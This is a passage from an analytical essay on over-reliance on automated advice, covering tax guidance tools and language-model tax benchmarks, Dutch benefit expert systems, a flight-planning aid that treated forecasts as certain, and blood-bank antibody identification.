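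Alice can still argue that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. The tool lets users print their questions and answers, which might help her show what she relied on. But relying on informal guidance does not automatically excuse a mistake. In one case, the Tax Court rejected this defence from an attorney who had relied on a tax form's instructions, because his education and experience should have led him to seek professional advice.

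In the whitening case, by contrast, the Assistant's answer costs Alice $220 if she could have deducted $1,000 at the same 22% rate. She has some grounds for a claim, because when the IRS ruled that people could not deduct whitening for teeth discoloured by age, it noted that no disfiguring disease or treatment had caused the discolouration. Blank and Osofsky infer that whitening after chemotherapy might qualify. But the IRS also noted that the discolouration wasn't a deformity, so it might well refuse her claim.

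The Assistant's reply, "The teeth whitening expenses are not a deductible expense", doesn't indicate this uncertainty. Alice bears the whole loss and has no reason to suspect it. If she finds out after the deadline for amending her return, she probably can't get more time by showing that the IRS misled her. Yet 56% of people in the survey expected her to get extra time in the whitening case, and 52% in the trip case. In the two cases where the guidance was too favourable, 41% and 48% expected her to escape a penalty.

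Cauble suggests asking users whether a procedure was cosmetic, which would distinguish the model from the person who lost their teeth. That works when a rule has only a few exceptions. When the answer depends on many circumstances, it may be better to direct users to the relevant part of a publication, much as the US immigration agency's online tool does.

### Advice from a chatbot

An AI chatbot has no fixed menu, so the model could type that she wants the teeth for her career, and the chatbot could take that into account. But she would have to know that the reason matters, or the chatbot would have to ask.

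Lucas Swider's experiment, *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, has a control group, which the survey of IRS guidance lacks. The 302 participants read about Alex, a self-employed web developer who eats lunch at a café during video meetings with clients and wonders whether the meals are deductible. Four groups then read advice for or against the deduction from either a certified public accountant or an AI chatbot. The advice was otherwise the same. A fifth group, the control, got no advice. Participants predicted whether Alex would take the deduction and rated how sure they were, which gave a score from −10 (certain Alex would not) to 10 (certain Alex would).

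Without advice, the average score was about 4. Advice in favour of the deduction raised the score significantly, and advice against the deduction lowered the score below zero, whether the adviser was an accountant or a chatbot. Participants thought Alex would rely somewhat more on the accountant, apparently because they believed accountants know more about tax and are more committed to reducing it.

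The comparison with the unadvised group shows that a chatbot's answer can change a decision in either direction, so a wrong answer could replace a right one. It doesn't show how often that happens, because Swider deliberately chose a question on which the law is unclear, so there was no correct answer to score. Participants were also predicting what someone else, Alex, would choose, although people may be more honest about Alex's tax return than about their own.

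A conflicting answer from another source may not make people cautious. In *Experts, Commercial Software, and the Internal Revenue Service*, Reed, Wagner and colleagues had 146 taxpayers prepare their taxes with a professional, with commercial software and with IRS software. People's trust in a method predicted whether they would file, but consistency between the methods' results did not.

### How well language models complete tax returns

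*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 51 fairly simple federal tax returns for invented taxpayers. The best model got every checked line right on only 32% of the returns, or 52% when the test allowed an error of up to $5 on each line.

Many of the near misses occurred because the models often calculated tax from the percentage rates. This method is sensible, but the IRS requires taxpayers with taxable incomes below $100,000 to look up their tax in a table. For one taxpayer with $26,000 of taxable income, the rates gave $2,789 and the table gave $2,792. Models completed some of the simplest returns correctly but regularly made more serious errors on the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which have complicated eligibility rules.

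Scores had roughly doubled by autumn 2026. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, gave newer models the benchmark's returns for the 2025 tax year. With web search, GPT-6 got 66% of returns completely right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 got 48%. Without web search, none did better than 40%.

A model that gets a third of tax returns wrong may still be more accurate than the person using it. In Hageman's experiment, 79% of the students who worked on paper made at least one error, though their return was different from the ones the model was given.

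Han and colleagues got much better results when the models wrote a tax program instead of calculating each return themselves. GPT-6 translated the official forms and instructions into code, and the researchers' system ran the code on sample returns and sent any errors back for correction. The finished program got every return right in a separate set.

A program can get a perfect score on the test returns and still make errors on unusual ones. The test returns used only about 73% of the branches in the code, the alternative paths for taxpayers in different circumstances. The researchers also compared 50 individual calculations written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program and found that seven could give different results. In one, the model's code looked for the spouse's date of birth under a label with a missing colon, so it never counted a spouse aged 65 or over for a Virginia tax exemption.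 This error doesn't affect couples who are both under 65. Another difference came from an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

These returns came with all the necessary facts entered, so they could not test whether a model would ask about a missing one. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from DAPLab at Columbia University, tests this with 55 invented cases covering 63 tax issues. It withholds some facts, which the model can get only by asking a simulated taxpayer who answers only the specific question asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the strictest measure, getting every key field right in 64% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result right most often, in 82% of cases.

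DAPLab also breaks down errors by tax issue. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. This is the deduction that misled so many people in the artificial teeth case. Weaker models made mistakes across many issues, while stronger ones made most of theirs on a few.

Test results conflict on whether the arithmetic or the law is harder for models. In April 2026, micro1's *Realm* found that models passed about 50% of checks on figures copied from documents, but only 23% of checks on final amounts such as the tax due. The company blamed long chains of calculation. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tested newer models on corporate tax questions and found calculation the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 88%. No model scored above 74% on preparing filings or on working out which rules and rulings apply.

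The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. But if chatbots are improving faster at calculation than at choosing the right rules, the remaining errors will increasingly affect people to whom unusual rules apply. A taxpayer who has seen a chatbot get several ordinary returns right would then have little reason to doubt it when it gets an unusual one wrong.

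## Expert systems in Dutch benefit decisions

Most of the taxpayers in the previous sections were invented, but the evidence from Dutch benefit offices comes from real decisions that officials made with an expert system as part of their daily work. In *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*, Groothuis (2006) examined the files for 230 of these decisions to see whether each decision was lawful.

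Dutch administrative law had no special rules for automated decisions. An agency could use an expert system, but the resulting decisions had to meet the same requirements as those made by hand. These requirements came from the statute on the particular benefit and from general administrative law, which, for example, obliges an agency to state the reasons for a decision in the decision itself. Groothuis turned both sets of rules into a checklist and applied it to randomly chosen files.

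Groothuis then sorted the errors by kind and by how much the system helped with the part of the task that went wrong. The kinds were errors in the content of the decision, in its wording, and in the procedure that led to it. With full support, the system carries out that part of the task once it has the facts. With incomplete support, it does some of the work and the official does the rest. With no support, officials have only their own knowledge. This sorting might show whether mistakes cluster where the system's help is incomplete or missing, which an ordinary error count can't show.

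### Housing assistance: correct amounts, poor explanations

The Dutch Ministry of Planning developed an expert system called IHS in the late 1980s to decide applications for housing assistance. It handled 75% of applications without human involvement. For the other 25%, an official entered facts the program required. In both cases, the program wrote the decision, printed it and put it in an envelope, and nobody read the letter before it went out.

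Between July 1997 and July 1998, the ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications. Groothuis checked 200 of them and found 21 errors, 16 in the wording and 5 in the procedure. None were in the content, so every applicant in the sample got the right decision on the facts in the file.

The rules on housing assistance suit a computer because they are what lawyers call closed norms, which leave nothing to judgment. Although the rules are complicated, anyone who has the facts can work out the amount step by step, and a program will follow those steps the same way on every file. *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* (Timmer and Rietveld, 2019) reports that early legal expert systems worked best with relatively simple rules, such as one that checks whether someone is over 18. Judging by IHS, a program can also handle a long and intricate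 calculation if each step is that clear.

Even so, a clean sample of 200 can't rule out errors in unusual cases. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or some 15,000 decisions a year. If IHS miscalculated the grant for a type of household that made up one in 500 applications, around 2,000 households a year would get the wrong amount, and a random sample of 200 would include none of them about two times in three.

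The wording errors arose because IHS assembled its letters from standard blocks of text, a few of which left out steps in the reasoning. Applicants could see the result but couldn't follow how the ministry had reached it. Sixteen of the 200 letters (8%) had these errors, so if the sample was representative, about 80,000 applicants got such a letter that year. IHS therefore covered amounts more completely than explanations, although Groothuis classed both as fully supported, which means that the system does the whole job, even if it does it badly.

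In three of the five procedural errors, the program failed to check facts that the law required it to check. The other two were officials' typing mistakes, which did not affect the amount. Although there were only three, the missing checks could be serious, because even a correct calculation gives the wrong grant if the income is wrong. The applicant is the person most likely to spot a wrong income, but this is harder if the letter doesn't explain the calculation. Groothuis found no case in which this happened.

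### General assistance: 25 errors in 30 files

General assistance is a basic income benefit that Dutch municipalities administer. In the 1990s, a software company developed a program for it called MR-ABW, which about a fifth of municipalities were using at the time of the study. The official answers questions about the applicant, such as their date of birth and income, and the program displays an intermediate conclusion after each answer. It then drafts an advisory report and a decision, which the official can change in a word processor or print as they are.

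Groothuis examined 30 of the 1,145 decisions that one municipality made on first applications in 1999 and found 25 errors. The manager of the social security department discussed each one with Groothuis and agreed that there had been errors. One file can contain several errors, so fewer than 25 of the decisions may have been faulty. *Expert system support and juridical quality* (Groothuis and Svensson, 2000) had already reported the same results, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

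| Support from MR-ABW | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| All | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |

The one error under full support concerned a parent with a child under five. The law allowed the municipality to disregard part of such a parent's earnings, which would have raised the benefit. MR-ABW contained this rule, but the official had probably answered one of the program's questions wrongly, so the program did not apply it.

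The 11 wording errors under incomplete support resemble those of IHS. Some drafts gave only part of the reasons, and others left important steps out of a calculation. But here an official had each draft on screen and could have added what was missing. Officials may have repaired other drafts, leaving no error for Groothuis to find, so the files can't show what share of the program's bad drafts they left uncorrected. The files do show that letting a person edit the text did not guarantee an adequate letter.

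### Sanctions without the circumstances

The other five errors under incomplete support all involved sanctions. Article 14(2) of the General Assistance Act listed circumstances that a municipality had to take into account before imposing a sanction on someone applying for or receiving assistance. MR-ABW supplied a draft text for the sanction but gave no help with the circumstances, and in these five cases the officials did not consider them.

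In an invented case, a woman gives up her job to look after her dying father and applies for assistance. The office usually sanctions people who resign, so when the official enters the resignation, the program drafts a decision with the usual sanction. The official should then consider whether her reason calls for a lighter sanction or none. But the program includes no question about this, and the draft already looks like a finished decision, so the official can complete every required step and print it without considering her reason.

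This is much like the passive use of the capital gains worksheet, except that the worksheet had a gap for only one kind of income. MR-ABW had a gap for every sanction, because everyone facing one has circumstances to consider, so all sanction cases were atypical for the program.

The worksheet also gave a figure that was certainly wrong, whereas some of the five sanctions might have stayed the same after proper consideration. Groothuis counts the lack of consideration as an error in content because the law requires it, but does not report how many sanctions should have been lighter. The five people did not get a fair assessment, and some may also have lost money.

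Hardship clauses let an agency depart from a rule in exceptional cases. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2006), following Groothuis's doctoral thesis, require an official to judge such cases instead of sending them through the expert system again. It is sensible to have a person handle what the program can't, but in the sanction cases the law and the program had already left the circumstances to an official, who still had to notice that there was something left to decide.

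### Did the officials rely on the program too much?

Groothuis concludes that errors arise especially where a system offers only limited support, and that users may rely on it too much and fail to use their own knowledge. The sanction cases fit this conclusion well, but there are several reasons to doubt that they establish it.

Nobody applied the checklist to similar files from officials who worked without an expert system, so it is unknown whether they would have remembered article 14(2). An official writing out the reasons for a sanction from scratch might have thought of the circumstances, but a busy one might equally have copied an earlier letter and changed the name. Most municipalities did not use MR-ABW, so a comparison with one of them would have been possible in principle, although some may have used other systems and offices differ in many other ways.

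The eight errors made without support from the program are the closest the study has to a baseline. They show that these officials made mistakes even when they had no draft to rely on. But the program may have contributed to these errors too, because someone who trusts it may assume it would have flagged anything important and so overlook tasks it doesn't cover.

Groothuis also counted errors without dividing them by the number of tasks at each level of support, and doing so could change the result. Suppose that each of the 30 files had involved four tasks with incomplete support and two with none. The 16 errors under incomplete support would then be out of 120 tasks, and the eight under no support would be out of 60. Both rates are 13%, so partial help would have been no worse than no help. If each file had instead involved two tasks with incomplete support and four with none, the rates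 would be 27% and 7%, so the error rate would have been four times as high with partial help as with none.

For the sanction rule, we don't know how many of the 30 decisions involved a sanction. If only five did, the officials never considered the circumstances. If 15 did, they considered them in two-thirds of the cases, and the program's omission of the circumstances was much less of an obstacle.

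Even proper error rates would mix the effect of the program with the difficulty of the work. Rules that leave no room for interpretation are the easiest to automate, so officials are often left with the hard tasks. Weighing somebody's personal circumstances, for example, is harder than looking up an age limit, with or without a computer. We would therefore expect more errors where the program gives incomplete support, even if it did not influence how officials think.

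The categories are not entirely consistent either. Groothuis recorded missing reasons in IHS letters as errors under full support, but missing reasons in MR-ABW drafts as errors under incomplete support. This may be because IHS sent its letters unread while MR-ABW left the final text to an official, but the standard text was defective in both cases. If the 11 MR-ABW letters had counted as fully supported, the totals for full, incomplete and no support would be 12, five and eight instead of one, 16 and eight, and most of the study's striking contrast would disappear. IHS showed no such contrast, because 19 of its 21 errors arose under full support.

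Finally, 30 files from one office is a very small sample. If the eight content errors were in eight different files, 27% of the files had one, but the office's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The five sanction errors also may not be independent. One official who had never learned the rule, or a local habit of printing the draft unchanged, could explain all five.

The study therefore gives good evidence that using an expert system did not guarantee lawful decisions, and that officials left out required work that the program did not prompt them to do. It makes over-reliance on the program a plausible explanation, but it can't show that applicants would have done better without the program.

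### The earlier studies of Tessec

According to Svensson (2002), however, several studies showed that an earlier expert system, Tessec, could improve decisions under the same General Assistance Act. Researchers developed Tessec in the 1980s, and Svensson says the later MR systems perform the same tasks and are very similar to it. If so, MR-ABW probably helped too, at least on average.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Groothuis describes the earlier tests of legal expert systems, including two on Tessec, as laboratory experiments, and the file studies as the first investigation of extensive use in daily practice. A program may improve decisions overall by getting dozens of ages, incomes and thresholds right, but also make officials more likely to overlook the circumstances behind a sanction.

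Municipalities never adopted Tessec, despite the favourable results, and its development stopped. Svensson attributes the later success of the MR systems to a change in attitudes towards the role of legislation. In a book chapter from the same year, *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making*, Svensson also cites the professional status of the officials and the closer scrutiny of their offices. The chapter warns against too much optimism and accepts that objections from legal scholars and social scientists had some validity. Because municipalities did not choose between the systems on the evidence about their results, a system's popularity is weak evidence that it improves decisions.

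A more recent experiment on government decisions included the control group that Groothuis's studies lacked. Janssen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Nottingham Trent University compared people who had no support with people who had suggestions from either fixed rules or machine learning. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The algorithms increased the number of correct decisions overall. Experience combined with explanations of the suggestions helped people detect the wrong ones, but even experienced participants missed some. These results support both the Tessec results and Groothuis's worry. They don't establish that the wrong suggestions caused harm, because the people who accepted one might have decided wrongly without it.

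Two Dutch experiments suggest why an official might accept a deficient draft. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga found that 84 people considered an expert system more objective and rational than a human adviser when the supporting arguments were the same. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) found that the 36 participants who always agreed with a system's incorrect advice experienced less mental effort. It is not clear whether trust in the program made people think less, or whether people who didn't want to think hard found it convenient to agree. Both seem likely enough in a benefit office with a queue of applications.

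### When the program is right and the decision is wrong

An agency that checks only the program's rules for faults will miss many of these problems. De Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002), in *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, looked for other causes of incorrect decisions. From the literature they identified five possible causes, all in the interaction between a program and its user. They then used this list to look for risks in a small case study of a Dutch municipality that processed claims for general income support with a knowledge-based system.

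Groothuis's files show different kinds of error in this interaction. The official who handled the young parent's application probably gave the program a wrong answer, so a clearer question might prevent that error. The officials who imposed the sanctions may have answered every question correctly, and a clearer question about the resignation would not have helped, because the missing question was about something else. In the letters with missing reasons, the program produced deficient text and the official let it through. Correcting the text would fix those letters even if the officials became no more attentive.

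Groothuis recommends extra training on the risks of relying too much on a system, and using citizens' complaints and court cases to find out where the system or its instructions need to change. Complaints are useful, but they will tend to miss the errors described here. A person who doesn't know that the office should have considered her circumstances has no reason to object that it didn't, and she won't find out from a letter that leaves out the reasoning.

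Question-and-answer systems remain common in Dutch benefit offices. *PKO Knowledge Systems*, an entry in the government's Algorithm Register, describes one that about 80 municipalities use and that was still listed as in use in 2026. The system turns complex decisions on assistance into simple dialogues and, according to the entry, generates "a legally correct and complete decision and report". Officials can depart from its proposed choices at any point. The city of Leeuwarden's entry for the same system, in the register's *Social Domain* listing, calls the risks very small, partly because employees can always intervene.

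That system may well be better than MR-ABW, and officials may spend the saved time on complicated applications, as Leeuwarden expects. But officials' ability to intervene is weak grounds for calling the risks very small. The officials in Groothuis's study could also change any draft, yet they sent out 11 letters with inadequate reasons and imposed five sanctions without considering the circumstances.

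## A flight-planning aid that treated forecasts as certain

The Dutch case files could not show what officials would have decided with less help from a program. An experiment with airline pilots comes closer to answering that kind of question. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 pilots the same four bad-weather problems and varied how much of the planning a computer did. The researchers knew in advance that the computer's advice on one of the problems was poor.

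Airliners rarely follow their original flight plan exactly. Storms build up, winds change and airports close, so the crew has to find another route that is safe and doesn't waste time or fuel. Air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, help choose the route. The task is less structured than tax. A computer can calculate the fuel and flying time for any route, but there is no formula for how far to stay from a storm that may grow, so experts have to rely partly on judgment to decide how good a route is.

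### Three versions of one program

The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about three hours on the study, half of it learning to use the program. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. The other listed the turbulence, arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four routes.

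Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the program filled in the altitudes, times and fuel. In the request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared, based on limits of no turbulence and no rain.

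The researchers told the automatic group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or plan their own. All three groups had access to the same weather information.

### Between two thunderstorms

The third problem was a summer flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, some with tops at 43,000 feet. The aircraft could climb only to 33,000 feet, so the pilot couldn't fly over the worst of them.

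He could go around to the east or west. The eastern route ran between two severe storms and very close to where the forecast placed an intense one. Layton and colleagues considered it a poor choice because summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could grow and join. The western route avoided the gap but had some turbulence.

The program recommended the eastern route because it treated the forecast as fact. If the forecast map had dry air between two storms, the program counted a route through the gap as free of rain, just like a route through clear sky far from any storm. It did not account for the chance that the gap would close.

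As a result, a cautious pilot who set the strictest limits would get the more dangerous route. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the program suggested going west, but when he allowed neither, it suggested flying between the storms.

| Version | Chose the eastern route | Chose another route | Worked out more than one kind of route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
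| Request | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Layton and colleagues predicted before the experiment that some of the automatic group would take the eastern route. But they report no significance test for the choice, and the groups are very small. If five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have gone east whichever version they used, random assignment would still split those five four to one or more unevenly about 30% of the time.

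*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route. The count is correct, but a difference of three pilots is too small to establish that the design was the cause.

### What the pilots examined

The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest that the automatic group did not simply obey the program. Nine of its ten pilots worked out more than one kind of route, significantly more than in the other groups, and all ten looked at the radar.

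One pilot who accepted the suggestion first compared it with the original route for time, fuel and turbulence, before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route, found moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over its last third, and rejected it, which left him with the eastern route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer to go west.

Several others in the automatic group reasoned similarly. They ruled out the western route because of one fault and accepted the program's suggestion without considering what might happen if the storms beside the suggested route moved or grew. Turbulence didn't have to rule out the western route. A pilot in the request group also got the eastern suggestion, then sketched a western route with moderate turbulence near the end. He raised the altitude of that leg to avoid the turbulence and chose the western route.

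The first problem, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois, gives stronger evidence that suggestions change what pilots examine. A line of storms blocked the original route, and all 30 pilots went around it to the north. The program's route turned back towards the destination quite close to the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with suggestions took that route, compared with two in the sketching group, where six stayed farther north. Such a large difference would very rarely occur by chance.

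Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one decision. Pilots who were sketching a route had to choose between a leg that stayed north and one that turned towards the destination. To choose, they enlarged the map around the storm, where they could see how close the second leg came to it. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than forecast. Most pilots who had a suggestion looked at the whole route on the national map, where it seemed clear of the weather. Half the automatic group never displayed the airways they could have used to build another route.

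The program had removed the step at which a pilot was most likely to notice the risk, much as the tax worksheet removed the clerk's decision about which rate applied. This did no harm on the first problem, because Layton and colleagues considered both northern routes reasonable. The evidence that it can lead to a dangerous difference comes from a few pilots on the third problem, so the statistically solid result concerns only a harmless one.

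Layton and colleagues object to calling any of this "overreliance", a term they consider too shallow to guide a designer. The word describes what happens when a pilot accepts a route and then says he prefers another, but it doesn't explain why someone who has checked the radar and sketched an alternative still ends up between two storms. Their own explanation is more useful, although they developed it partly from results they had not expected. Also, a pilot who didn't mention uncertainty may still have thought about it.

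### Where the suggestions helped

On the second problem, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the suggestions helped. The pilot could fly north or south of a line of storms, and the two routes were nearly the same length. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had a headwind and the northern route had a tailwind. Four of the sketching group went south, compared with one of the request group and none of the automatic group, a statistically significant difference. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

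Three pilots in the sketching group and seven in the request group never looked at the map of the winds, yet nine of the request group went north. Their program searched for the shortest route, so it may have been partly luck that it picked the side with the tailwind. Pilots who accepted its route without checking the winds got a good result here, but the same habit could have wasted time and fuel if the winds had been reversed.

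The sketching group also had trouble on the flight to San Antonio, where not all nine pilots who avoided the gap found a good alternative. One went around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. Two others made six attempts each before settling on a route, which could take up valuable time in the air.

The fourth problem, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had no clear best answer. Passing north of an isolated storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting toward that route, and pilots normally pass on the upwind side. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the northern route that the program suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, and Layton and colleagues treat this as a legitimate difference in preferences.

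The aid's help on one problem and harm on another resembles the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) say that more automation improves performance when it works as intended but harms performance more when it fails. They were replying to critics who doubted that the effect applies in complex real-world settings. The pilots' choices fit both parts of the effect, but only loosely, given the size of the groups.

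The break-even formula from the first section also applies to the second and third problems. Compared with sketching, automatic suggestions reduced inefficient choices by 40 percentage points on the second problem and increased dangerous ones by 30 points on the third. If both errors were equally bad, the suggestions would do more good than harm as long as fewer than 57% of flights resembled the third problem (0.40 / 0.70). But flying between two growing thunderstorms is much worse than arriving eight minutes late. If it is 100 times as bad, the break-even share falls to about 1.3% (0.40 / 30.40). These figures are only illustrative, because they come from two problems and ten pilots per group.

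### What the comparison can and can't establish

Even if the suggestion caused the poor choices, the experiment doesn't show that the pilots would have done better with no aid, because the sketching group also had a weather map, a fuel calculator and a program that chose efficient altitudes. One pilot remarked that a Boeing 767 crew could check the fuel and time for a new destination, but would have to get out a map and measure to do the same for a whole new route.

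The experiment measures the effect of adding suggestions to a tool that already displays the weather and calculates fuel. An airline deciding whether to switch on suggestions needs this comparison, but the experiment doesn't compare the tool with unaided work. A pilot with only a paper map couldn't have seen where the storms were forecast to be, so he might have missed the danger in the gap, or he might have stayed well away from all the storms.

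The judgment against the eastern route is also open to question, because nobody flew it. Layton and colleagues used real weather data, but they judged the route by its risk rather than by what the storms later did. That is the right way to judge a decision under uncertainty, although experts can disagree about how much risk is too much. Eight of the 30 pilots chose the route, so its faults can't have been obvious to everyone, but two of those eight, one from the automatic group and one from the sketching group, said in the debriefing that the western route was better.

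Layton and colleagues chose this problem because the program handled it badly, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often pilots accept poor advice in general. Everyone also got the problems in the same order, and the automatic group saw the poor suggestion after two good ones, which may have made them less wary and more likely to accept it. This effect could be larger in practice, because a pilot who had used a reliable program for years would have seen hundreds of good suggestions.

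### Dispatchers and early suggestions

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical study of 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes for a living. In a joint analysis of the pilots and dispatchers published in 1997, Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect how a person assesses a situation and which solution they prefer when it comes early in their own evaluation of the problem. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

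The aid's effect on how dispatchers assess the weather matters because they do this before choosing between routes. A dispatcher who starts with only a weather map has to work out where the storms are heading and which areas are likely to stay open. A dispatcher who starts with a route already on the screen may only check whether it touches a storm. The eastern route would pass that check on the forecast map, because the program had selected it to avoid the forecast storms.

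The dispatcher study makes it less likely that the findings are peculiar to pilots. But the dispatchers used the same program in the same experiment, so the study didn't test a new kind of brittle case. A problem with a different hidden fault would have been a stronger test of whether the harm generalises.

The experiment shows that suggestions influenced pilots, but it also leaves uncertain whether later suggestions would have influenced them less, because none of the three versions withheld the suggestion until the user had chosen a route. The nearest comparison is between the automatic group, who saw a suggestion immediately, and the request group, who could ask for one. Their final choices were similar. Nine in each group took the program's route on the first problem, and on the third, four of the automatic group and three of the request group took the poor one. But they reached those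 choices differently, with far more of the automatic group working out more than one kind of route on the third problem. Some pilots in the request group also got their suggestions early, because they asked after only a brief look at the weather. Critiquing systems, which comment only after the person has begun work, allow a more direct test of timing.

The joint analysis distinguishes four sources of brittleness. Two are the unforeseen situations and deliberate simplifications mentioned in the first section. The other two are designers' failures to predict how their system will behave in a particular situation and their mistakes in implementing the intended design.

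The flight planner treated forecasts as certain, which was a known simplification. A designer who accepted it might still not foresee that strict limits on rain would send an aircraft between two storms. Mistakes in implementation include ordinary programming errors, such as the missing colon in the Virginia tax calculation. Designers can warn users about a known simplification, but not about a situation or a bug that nobody has noticed.

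Layton and colleagues expected pilots who were given suggestions to think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but did not realise that this would affect the pilots' route choices on the first problem. They admit that they had "unintentionally mimicked" the automatic group by failing to consider the uncertainty themselves. They advise other designers to work out in detail how users might think and act in each specific situation, and then to test the design with real users.

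### The pilot as a safeguard

The usual defence against brittleness is to keep a human expert "in the loop" to make the final decision. The joint analysis calls this the typical "safety valve". The automatic group met almost every condition this defence could require. They were experienced professionals with full authority to reject the suggestion, and they had the relevant weather information and tools for finding another route.

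Six of the ten rejected the poor suggestion, which is much better than a fully automatic system that would have followed it every time. But an airline that relied on pilots to catch errors could easily overestimate the protection if it assumed that pilots would accept a poor route only as often as they choose one by themselves. In the experiment, 10% of pilots chose such a route by themselves, and 40% accepted it when the program suggested it. The groups are too small to determine either rate, but the assumption fails whenever a suggestion changes what the pilot examines, because the pilot's check is then no longer independent of the program's error.

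Giving the pilot more of the work doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The one pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route planned it himself, one leg at a time. From Pueblo, Colorado, he headed for Amarillo because it was farther from a nearby storm, then picked the next point the same way. He never compared the complete route with a western one. When he planned the first legs, he was also looking at the forecast for an hour later, although the current map showed no storms just south of Pueblo.

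Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that designers should avoid excessive automation to keep people involved. They suggest that the program could calculate the best route on each side of a storm and let pilots choose, which might make them look more closely at the weather. The program could also warn pilots about routes too close to a developing storm, or not suggest those routes. They did not test these ideas, and they caution that pilots might consider only the routes the program suggests and miss a better one.

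Some current dispatch software resembles the first of these proposals. Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (2026) describes a system that fully calculates several routes at once so that dispatchers can compare them. This gives dispatchers more options, but if every calculation uses the same mistaken forecast, all the routes may have the same fault.

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from a route-planning program called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, according to Aerospace America. They were clearly willing to reject suggestions, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how well they told good suggestions from bad ones, because they could reject two-thirds and still accept the dangerous ones. To measure that, the airline would have to assess both accepted and rejected routes, including some that the program had got wrong.

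## The same blood-typing program as assistant and as critic

Some of the Ohio State University researchers who worked on the flight planner came closer to testing whether advice does less damage when it comes later, using two versions of an expert system for blood banks. One version did parts of the technologist's job on request. The other left the work to the technologist and commented on apparent mistakes.

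### Finding a patient's antibodies

Red blood cells carry molecules called antigens, which differ from person to person. After a transfusion or a pregnancy, someone may form antibodies against antigens that their own cells lack. If they later receive blood with one of those antigens, the antibodies can destroy the transfused cells, which is sometimes fatal for the patient. *Introduction to Antibody Identification*, a set of University of Utah teaching slides by Rhees, therefore lists screening for these antibodies as a requirement for anyone due to receive blood and for prenatal testing. When a screen is positive, a technologist has to work out which antibodies the patient has.

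The technologist mixes the patient's serum, the fluid that contains the antibodies, with a panel of red cells whose antigens are known. The standard method is to rule out antibodies using the cells that don't react. If a cell that carries the K antigen doesn't react, the patient presumably has no antibody against K (anti-K), and the technologist crosses out anti-K.

Here is a small invented panel with the reactions of two patients. Real panels have more cells and many more antigens.

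| Cell | S | s | K | E | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | yes | – | yes | no reaction | reaction |
| 2 | yes | yes | – | – | no reaction | no reaction |
| 3 | yes | – | yes | – | reaction | no reaction |
| 4 | – | yes | yes | yes | reaction | reaction |

The first patient has anti-K. Cells 1 and 2 don't react, and between them they carry the S, s and E antigens, so the technologist crosses out anti-S, anti-s and anti-E. That leaves anti-K, which is correct.

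The second patient has a weak anti-s and no anti-E, but cell 2 seems to rule out anti-s. Cell 3 rules out anti-S and anti-K, which leaves only anti-E. Anti-E fits perfectly, because both cells that reacted carry E and the other two don't. A hospital that trusted this result would look for blood without E and might well give the patient blood with s.

The mistake was to use cell 2. S and s are two versions of one antigen, and a cell that carries both has less of each. Miller, Smith and colleagues (1993), in *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science*, explain that such a cell may react weakly with anti-s, or not at all. Without cell 2, the panel can't distinguish anti-s from anti-E. The technologist needs another cell that carries s but neither S nor E. If it reacts, the patient has anti-s, and the technologist can then test for anti-E with a cell that carries E but not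 s.

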